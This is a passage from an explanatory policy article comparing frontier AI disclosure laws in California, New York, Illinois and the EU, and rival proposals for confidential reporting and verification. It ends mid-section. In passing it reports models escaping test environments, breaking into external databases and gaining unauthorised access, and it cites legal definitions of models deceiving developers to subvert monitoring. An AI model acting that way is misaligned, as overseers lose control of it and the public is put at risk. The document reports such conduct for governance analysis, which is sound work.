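# Scheduled public disclosure by frontier AI developers, and why first reports say little

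## What frontier AI developers must disclose, to whom and when

Scheduled public disclosure is a form of AI regulation in which a government requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to report, at times set by law, on what those models can do, which dangers the company tested for and what it does to contain them. The case for requiring these reports is that the developer has nearly all the evidence on whether its model is dangerous, since it trains, tests and often uses the model internally before anyone outside can try it. The public and the officials who would have to respond to a disaster have little of that evidence. In the opening findings of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient",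 and they made reporting compulsory.

California's SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, a bill on the same kind of model that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 follows the report of a working group he then convened, and analysts for a State Assembly committee described it as a "very light-touch approach". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The two laws differed a good deal at first, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's into line with California's, according to *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It did so despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law regulating AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI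 Safety Law* (2026). Congress has a bill, the FRONTIER Act, but has not passed it. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before any of these state laws was enacted.

Anyone drafting a disclosure law has to decide what triggers a report, who receives it, and what the developer may withhold. A release can trigger a release report, while a periodic report is due on a set schedule, whether or not the company has released anything. An accident can also trigger a report, as can an official's order to report on a named matter outside the regular cycle, here called an ad hoc demand. The recipient may be the general public or a few cleared staff in one state office. A redaction is anything the developer withholds from a published document. These choices are independent, so a frequent report need not be public. In California, the most frequent report goes to a single agency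 and the public never sees it.

### Which companies, and which dangers

All three states use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It becomes a large frontier developer, with the most extensive duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature expected these thresholds to become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

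The reports deal with catastrophic risk, which is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than one billion dollars in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software where the model contributed nothing material.

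The definition therefore excludes a model that harms many people one at a time, however large the total, as well as a biased hiring tool. Other laws may cover those harms, but a company can comply fully with SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois act without mentioning them.

### The published framework

A large frontier developer must first publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that American state bills are converging on this requirement, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

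SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects. The developer must describe how it draws on national and international standards, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests against them, applies safeguards after testing, and reviews the test results and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe its use of outside assessors, its criteria for updating the framework, its security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), its handling of incidents, its internal governance, and its management of risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

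The developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards, but a separate clause requires it to comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty. That gives the framework some force, but it also rewards vagueness, since a company can hardly breach a promise that it worded loosely enough. New York tightened the language slightly. California asks how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* calls for a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Illinois kept California's wording.

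A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If it leaves the framework unchanged, it doesn't have to publish anything new, so readers may well find the same document a year later.

### What a release sets off

A developer must publish a release report, which the statutes call a transparency report, before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer, large or not, must include seven items, none of which concerns the model's dangers: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

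Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model. They may put all this in a longer document, such as the system cards many companies already publish with their models.

The requirement to publish "summaries" sets no minimum level of detail. The California Legislature encouraged developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice, but said in the same sentence that it did not require them to. So a developer can write a report that covers every heading but is too vague for a reader to check or compare with a rival's, and still have a fair claim to have complied. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes one useful addition by requiring large developers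 to supply the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. This helps readers compare reports but does not make vague statements clearer.

Whether a report is due depends on two definitions. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count, nor does internal use, so a model can run in-house for months without a release report. The developer decides, at least initially, which changes make a model "substantially modified" and so require a new report, and must explain in its framework how it decides.

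Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Developers may redact information for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, if they describe and justify what they removed.

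### The quarterly report that stays confidential

Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before any public release or without one. It matters because release reports don't cover it. A company may use its newest model to write code or run experiments while outsiders still have the previous version. Some of the dangers in the statutory definition, above all a model evading its developer's control, can arise even if no customer ever uses the model.

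Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. This is the most frequent scheduled duty in the act. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The California Legislature justified this confidentiality at the end of the bill, saying that such assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

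The quarterly schedule is also only a default. A developer may follow "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies and communicates to the office in writing, and SB 53 does not give the office a right to refuse. A company could choose to report twice a year, though it would have to argue that this was reasonable, and the attorney general could presumably dispute that in court. In New York, a developer may request a different schedule, but it takes effect only if the responsible office, a new unit within the Department of Financial Services, agrees. Illinois has a clumsier version in which the developer specifies the schedule and the state's emergency management agency must agree to it.

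The duty to summarise "any assessment" covers only assessments that exist. The obligation to carry one out comes from the company's own framework, which must cover risks from internal use and which the company must follow. How much the state receives each quarter therefore depends on how much testing the company committed itself to.

New York shields its summaries from disclosure as California does, but the bill appears to contain a drafting error. The exemption for internal-use assessments refers to section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. The drafters probably moved the duty from its place in California's text without updating the cross-reference.

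### Incidents, and what the states will publish about them

Developers must also report a critical safety incident, which all three states define in the same four ways:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
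- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

These thresholds are high. For example, the theft of a frontier model's weights does not count under the first heading if nobody is harmed. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has a broader version of that heading, under which property damage is enough.

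California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

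From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first yearly incident report is due on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's on 1 January 2029. California's requirement does not extend to the internal-use summaries that developers file quarterly, so the act makes no provision for their contents to reach the public, even in aggregate. In New York and Illinois, the yearly report must also include any information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

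New York's office may make rules, a power California did not give its own office. In doing so, it may consider reporting or publication requirements beyond those described here.

### The Illinois audit

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois otherwise follows the same template closely. The one large difference is a yearly independent audit, which no American state had previously required of frontier developers.

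A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published, although the company may insist that the auditor read these on the company's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated, how good its internal controls are, and how the audit was done. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the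 state.

The audit is a form of independent verification, in which a qualified outside body with access to unredacted material checks a developer's claims. It covers compliance with the act's reporting section, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak framework to the letter. Even so, the auditor can check material that the public cannot see. Surprisingly, the agency and the attorney general may see the audit report only on request and "with redactions".

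New York and Illinois also require companies to file a disclosure statement, which lists their names, addresses, main owners and contact persons and has little to do with safety. Companies must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the model changes hands or the facts change materially. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed and charge them for the cost of running the scheme.

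### Europe's public document is about data

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, a much wider group than the American frontier developers. All of them, including those that release their models under open-source licences, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template. Providers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, both on their website and alongside the model wherever they distribute it.

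The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so the template requires providers to list the large public datasets they used and describe what they scraped from the web. They must also name the top 10 per cent of internet domains by volume of scraped content; smaller firms name the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For commercially licensed data, providers need only state that licences exist and whether the material is text, images or something else. They report quantities in very broad bands. The middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), a ten-thousandfold range. Parts of the summary are deliberately vague because the European Commission was weighing transparency against trade secrets. The template has no questions about catastrophic risk.

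Under the notice, a provider must update the summary every six months when it further trains its model on additional data that calls for a change to the summary, and sooner if the change is materially significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also mentions six-monthly updates, which, read on its own, could suggest that every provider must update on a fixed schedule. A provider that does no further training owes no update, so the summary is not a periodic report in the sense used here.

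The EU's act handles safety reporting separately, through extra duties on providers of the most advanced models, those with what it calls systemic risk. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily as a way to show compliance. Signatories send a safety framework and a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office can also request information directly from providers. Most EU safety reporting therefore stays between company and regulator, although the data summary is public. The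 American states require developers to publish the release report, while the summary of internal use goes only to officials.

### Penalties and starting dates

| Law | Document | Trigger or interval | Recipient | Public or confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | Yearly review; new version within 30 days of a material change | Anyone | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
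| California SB 53 | Release report | New or substantially modified model deployed | Anyone | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | Confidential | $1 million per violation |
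| New York RAISE | Framework and release report | As in California | Anyone | Public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| New York RAISE | Internal-use summary | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential | As above |
| New York RAISE | Incident report | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Same office; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | Confidential | As above |
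| New York RAISE | Disclosure statement | Every two years, or on a material change | Same office | List of filers public | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid charges |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework (from 2028) and release report | As in California | Anyone | Public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Internal-use summary | Every three months, or a schedule the agency agrees to | State emergency management agency | Confidential | As above |
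| Illinois SB 315 | Incident report | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Agency and attorney general; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | Confidential | As above |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit (from 2028) | Yearly | Anyone; agency and attorney general | Summary and redacted report public | As above |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statement | Yearly, or on a material change | Agency | List of filers public | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid charges |
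| EU AI Act | Training-content summary | Model placed on the EU market; six-monthly only if further training calls for it | Anyone | Public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Safety framework and model report | Model with systemic risk placed on the market, with later updates | AI Office | Mostly confidential | As above, for breach of the act |

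The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. For a developer just over the 500-million-dollar line, one million dollars is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. The caps apply per violation, so a company that neglected several duties could owe several times as much. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover above 500 million euros, the point at which 3 per cent of turnover equals the fixed limit of 15 million. A provider with a turnover of 10 billion euros would risk a fine of up to 300 million. In the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. A smaller frontier developer that skipped its release report would be breaking the law, but the penalty clauses do not apply to it.

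Many of the requirements in this table had not taken effect by early December 2026. The codified text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most duties in Illinois start the same day, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later. Throughout 2027, a large developer's release report in Illinois must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because a developer of that size will already have a framework for California.

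California's SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, and in that year California was the only American state that could require release reports and quarterly summaries. In Europe, developers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date for the AI Office to start supervising and enforcing this duty. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries.

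## The case for public reports on a fixed schedule

California's law grew out of an argument about when to regulate AI. The technology changes so quickly that lawmakers may lock in the wrong rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took this "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They proposed that developers publish more of what they know, so that lawmakers could later choose rules on better evidence. They wrote for Newsom's working group and took no position on any particular bill.

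They call the approach "trust but verify". The state relies on the expertise of developers, who understand their models best, and makes sure that others can check their claims. The proposal would often make the disclosure public, since citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice first when a technology does harm, and governments have few people to look. Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so publishing it should cost them fairly little. SB 53 accepted a trade-off, since its public disclosures contain less detail than the private ones that companies make in the EU, as Senator Scott Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*.

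The California working group drew heavily on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In 1998 the four largest settled with 52 American states and territories, at an estimated cost of 200 to 240 billion dollars over 25 years. Oil companies also knew that their products could cause harm. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that earlier access to this research would have allowed earlier action, but they do not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

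These cases are better evidence for checking than for publication. Tobacco and oil companies spoke to the public and misled it. The paper concedes this, calling transparency necessary but insufficient. Its success stories are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. In each, governments made rules about the product itself, so none shows a reporting duty working on its own.

Supporters restated the argument in November 2026, after the law's first months in force, in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into external databases. They still defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules, but call it a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Their endorsement is not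 independent, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first, also worked on the second. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another of the writers now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential summaries.

The evidence dilemma is a reason to disclose something, but supporters need other arguments for why the reports should be comparable, regular or legally binding.

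### Comparing one company with another

A single safety report is hard to judge. If a developer reports that it tested a model for help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable, readers can't tell whether the tests were unusually thorough or unusually light. When several developers publish under the same headings, readers can compare the reports and notice, for example, that one company states a threshold that another avoids stating. Customers, journalists and officials can then press the second company to explain. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues expect this pressure to produce a "race to the top" in safety practices, provided third parties also verify the claims.

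Outsiders already make such comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and reasons, so a developer can see where it fell short and other readers can dispute the judgment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives each company specific advice in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It urges OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic to replace qualitative risk thresholds with quantitative ones. Outsiders could hardly offer such specific criticism if they could not read the companies' policies.

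Comparing test results is harder than comparing policies. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI policy proposal, that comparable transparency reports depend on methods that do not yet exist. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) describe one misleading comparison in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*. Google compared its Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark. Readers who saw only the two scores would not have known that Google had given Gemini 32 examples and prompted it to reason step by step, while GPT-4 had five examples and no such prompt.

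### A hundred questions for every developer

Well before California had a law, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed as a remedy that developers publish periodic reports on their foundation models (general-purpose models that can support many applications). They based the idea on the transparency reports of social media companies, which for over a decade had published figures on government requests for user data, content removals and the enforcement of their own policies.

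The authors thought the best social media reports gathered information in one place, arranged it under predictable headings and supplied enough context for readers to interpret it. But the companies chose what to include, so they could report mainly on matters that flattered them. They also used different measures and often failed to explain how they had calculated their figures. The proposal therefore adds three principles: someone other than the company specifies the contents, every company reports in the same form, and each figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated.

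Each report would cover 100 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring project by many of the same researchers. Some indicators concern what goes into a model, including data, labour, computing power and energy. Others concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the measures to reduce those risks. The rest cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and how often the developer catches violations of its usage policy. Developers would publish the report on their own websites and wherever else they distribute the model, and a government could collect all the reports in a single database.

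The paper includes an example report compiled from the best existing disclosures of nine developers. At least one developer disclosed something on 82 of the 100 indicators. This weakens the objection that disclosure is commercially impossible, although a fact that one company can publish without harm could be valuable to another's competitors. No major developer was transparent on the remaining 18, which include several about labour and actual use. The composite report was far better than a typical company's, since ten leading developers averaged only 37 points out of 100 on the index in 2023.

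Governments were asking for much less than the 2024 proposal. Of its indicators, the EU's AI Act covered 30, the most of any of the six official policies and proposals compared, and 57 appeared in none of the six. SB 53 is narrower still. It doesn't cover labour or energy, and it requires summaries where the 2024 proposal would require defined answers.

The proposal has had a small trial. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) published reports on individual developers, after the developers had validated them, and described these as rudimentary versions of the proposed reports. But nobody has estimated what the full version would cost. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues left costs out of their design, though they acknowledged that social media companies had spent heavily on their own reports and that some critics thought the money would have done more good in content moderation.

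### A date the company does not choose

A company that reports voluntarily can publish when it has good news and stay quiet when it doesn't. A legal deadline removes that choice. It also makes silence informative, because readers who know a report was due in March can ask in April where it is.

The best evidence for this comes from social media. Google began reporting government requests in 2010, and 88 technology companies had published transparency reports by 2021. New voluntary reporting from the major platforms then fell steeply, and X, formerly Twitter, stopped updating its transparency site. Meanwhile, the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year. X was among the 19 platforms in the first round, and its report included embarrassing staffing figures. The company had more than 2,000 content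 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two for each of several other European languages, including Dutch, Italian and Polish.

X probably would not have volunteered those figures without a deadline, but the specific questions also mattered. Reports in that round covered defined matters such as staffing by language and error rates in moderation. A deadline without such questions might have produced only general reassurances. The proposal makes a similar point about American financial reporting. Listed companies must file yearly and quarterly reports, and extra ones after sudden events such as a bankruptcy. Investors can compare these reports because they are backed by common accounting rules and auditing standards, which frontier AI does not yet have.

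The American AI laws reflect this argument only partly, because the timing of release reports depends on the developer and the quarterly summaries stay confidential. The yearly audit report in Illinois will come closest to a public report on a fixed schedule.

### Turning a promise into a duty

A company that breaks a voluntary safety policy risks only embarrassment. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its safety promises also violates the law and may face a penalty.

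This also helps employees who want to expose a problem. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note that many existing whistleblower protections focus on violations of the law, and a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any law. If lying about compliance is illegal, an employee who reveals the lie is reporting a violation of the law and has a better claim to protection.

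Anthropic (2025) used the same reasoning in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, a framework published in July 2025, before California's legislature passed SB 53. The company, which develops the Claude models, wanted rules that a state, Congress or an international body could adopt. The rules would apply only to the largest developers, which lawmakers would identify by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. As examples, Anthropic suggested a cut-off of around 100 million dollars in yearly revenue, or around one billion dollars a year in research and development or capital spending. California later set its revenue cut-off five times as high.

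Each covered developer would write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from a model acting autonomously in ways its developer did not intend. The developer would publish the framework on its website, with reasonable redactions, and certify that it was complying. When it deployed a model, it would also publish a system card summarising its tests, their results and any safeguards the model needed, and it would update the card after a substantial revision. A company's certification of its own conduct is weak evidence by itself, but this one would carry legal weight because false statements about compliance would be illegal.

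Anthropic argued against more prescriptive rules, saying that testing methods go out of date within months. None of the principles listed in its framework sets a recurring date for reports, so the framework supports public disclosure and legal enforcement more than a fixed schedule.

Anthropic has an interest in mandatory disclosure. It acknowledges that the required framework resembles its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law would demand little that it didn't already do, while preventing competitors from doing less. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, and it welcomed a law that would hold every covered model to that standard. Disclosure also costs developers less than most other forms of regulation. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI too supports a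 national framework that builds on the state laws.

Self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which it had published by June 2026, Anthropic says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments need a larger role. Anthropic, one of the main corporate supporters of disclosure, now treats it as a minimum, and that position is harder to dismiss as a bid for light regulation.

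As Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, Anthropic said that SB 53 would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That does not rule out abandoning them openly. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic said it would keep both a compliance framework for SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further than the law. The Future of Life Institute later criticised the company for retreating, in version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, from its commitments to pause development. Critics could see the change, but SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from making it.

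Enforcement also depends on someone discovering a false statement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The ban therefore works much better against a lie that several employees know about than against a claim that nobody inside the company has tested.

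### A thin report as a baseline

Supporters argue that even a thin first report is useful because it records which dangers the company considered, which tests it named and how it described its thresholds. When the next report appears, readers can see whether the company has dropped a test or moved a threshold, and can ask why. Without the first report, the company could make the same change without anyone outside knowing.

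Omissions can be useful too, if the report makes them visible. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues want developers to keep a heading even when they decline to fill it in, and to give their reasons where possible. They cite OpenAI's statement that it would not disclose GPT-4's size or training data because of competition and safety. Readers learn little about GPT-4 from this statement, but they know what is missing and can look for it in the next report.

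The case for a fixed schedule depends on the second report covering the same questions as the first. A company that can choose new headings or a new test each year can make its reports impossible to compare, even if everything in them is true. SB 53 doesn't prescribe measures, so reports under it will provide a firmer baseline for policies than for test results. A first report so vague that almost any later conduct would fit it provides no useful baseline.

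### What supporters still have to show

All of this depends on people reading the reports and acting on them. The scoring projects show that specialists read the frameworks, but a low score has no effect until a developer, customer or lawmaker responds to it.

California's latest proposals are an early and awkward test of the claim that public reports supply the evidence for later rules. On 18 November 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom released an expert group's recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing and take the power to order a dangerous model shut down. If the claim is right, public reports should be among the reasons for these proposals. The announcement instead stresses dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited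 weaknesses in outside platforms. Companies did disclose some of what went wrong, and Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access by its models on 30 July, but they did so because of the incidents rather than because a scheduled report was due.

The case for scheduled reports also depends on the reports improving over time. To show that they do, supporters would need to find developers who answered questions in their second reports that they had avoided in their first, and some evidence that criticism or a rival's better report led them to do so. If companies mostly reissue the same text with a new date, lawmakers who chose disclosure in order to learn more will have learned little by waiting.

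## The rival cases: confidential reporting, outside verification and fewer mandates

Critics object to public reports for different reasons. Some think a company will always tell the public less than it would tell a trusted official, so the fullest reports should go to government in confidence. Others care more about whether someone competent has checked a report than about who reads it. Trade associations and some legal scholars doubt that compulsory disclosure is worth the trouble, whoever receives it.

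### Telling officials more than the public

A developer may say little about a dangerous model for fear of revealing commercial secrets, damaging its reputation, inviting lawsuits, or admitting to problems while its competitors stay quiet. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list all of these fears in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and design a reporting system around them. The best argument for reporting to a smaller audience is that publication makes each of these fears worse.

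Under their proposal, what a developer reports depends on who will receive it:

| Information | Government | Other participating developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs, including design, data and computing power | Yes | No | No |
| Current and expected uses of the model, with usage figures | Yes | No | No |
| Results of safety tests before and after release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
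| Accidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or help with weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, security and internal risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table does not include the public. In cybersecurity, for example, only officials would learn which data centres a developer used for training and which known flaws its software had. Officials, rival developers and outside experts would all see the results of attempts to break into the company's systems and a description of any case where criminals had used malware that the model wrote.

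A developer receives information from its rivals only if it contributes some, so no company can learn from the others' accidents while hiding its own. The version sent to rivals and experts may leave out the developer's name, but officials would normally know it. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that companies pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as they report in good faith.

They warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage a company from testing thoroughly, since it can't be made to disclose what it never found out. This problem applies especially to public reports. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that a company's reports can't be used to sue it. SB 53 has no such rule for test results.

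The line between what officials see and what others see is hard to draw. The proposal would share safeguards widely but not information that gives a developer a commercial advantage, and a technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is both. In biology, tests of whether a model can design experiments would go only to government, while tests of whether it can help someone make a pathogen would go to everyone in the scheme, but a single test could easily measure both abilities. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap and offer examples instead of a definition.

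Three of the ten authors, including Kolt, were at Google DeepMind when they did the work, and a scheme that keeps embarrassing material from the public suits a developer. But the proposal would also require much more than the state laws do, none of which requires a company to describe a training run it hasn't started.

California moved some way towards confidential reporting in the last weeks before it passed SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for models used internally. Amendments required confidential summaries instead, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The committee's staff list the change among those made to satisfy opponents.

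Kolt and colleagues would give officials test results, and even the underlying code and data, because officials can keep them safe. The amendment kept the secrecy but not much of the detail, so California's officials get a summary. That summary can be just as thin as one on a public website, and far fewer people can notice if it is.

Confidential reporting also needs a recipient who can use the reports. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body should be able to protect the information, understand it, act on it and stay independent, and they concede that governments will have to build most of these abilities. California chose an emergency-management office. At the federal level, the natural recipient is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's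 *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A later administration could reorganise or close it without asking Congress.

Supporters of public reports reply that an academic or a rival may spot the gap in a weak report posted on a website, whereas catching it in a government file depends on one office having the time and skill to question the report. Kolt and colleagues partly accept this. They would show the safety material to outside experts and use approved auditors to catch false reports, which makes their scheme less secretive than the one California adopted.

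### Checking what companies report

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a more basic complaint about SB 53 than the lack of routine checks described earlier. Even a perfect check would show only that a company had kept its own promises. A developer could meet the duty to publish a framework by writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. If its tests revealed a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 would not in itself require the developer to do anything about it. Newsom conceded that the law "does a little, not enough".

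ARI wanted federal law to do more, and in August 2026 it set out how in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The plan separates two kinds of check. One establishes whether a company follows its published framework. The other establishes whether the framework is good enough, and for that the government has to define "good enough" first. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk:

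- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- large-scale manipulation
- models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control

The regulator would raise the standards as practice improved, and could relax a technical requirement only if the public stayed at least as safe as before. Developers would keep publishing their frameworks and release reports, and would add regular risk reports after release.

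At the start, government staff would do all the checking. ARI's model is the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams to supervise the largest American banks. Private verifiers would come in later, one risk area at a time, once officials had certified that enough competent ones existed. Developers would pay the verifiers' fees into a fund run by the regulator, so that no company paid its verifier directly. Only the government would ever judge whether a framework was adequate.

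ARI also gives confidential reports a large role. Every quarter, developers would tell the government how much of their own AI research they had automated, using auditable measures such as the share of computing power that models use without human direction. They would also have to file within four business days of a major change. The design copies the quarterly and sudden-event reports of American listed companies, except that most of the information would stay confidential. The public would see summaries of the filings on safety, testing and human oversight, and a periodic overview of the industry.

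### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring private verifiers in much sooner. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. It sorts companies by size, looking at the previous three years:

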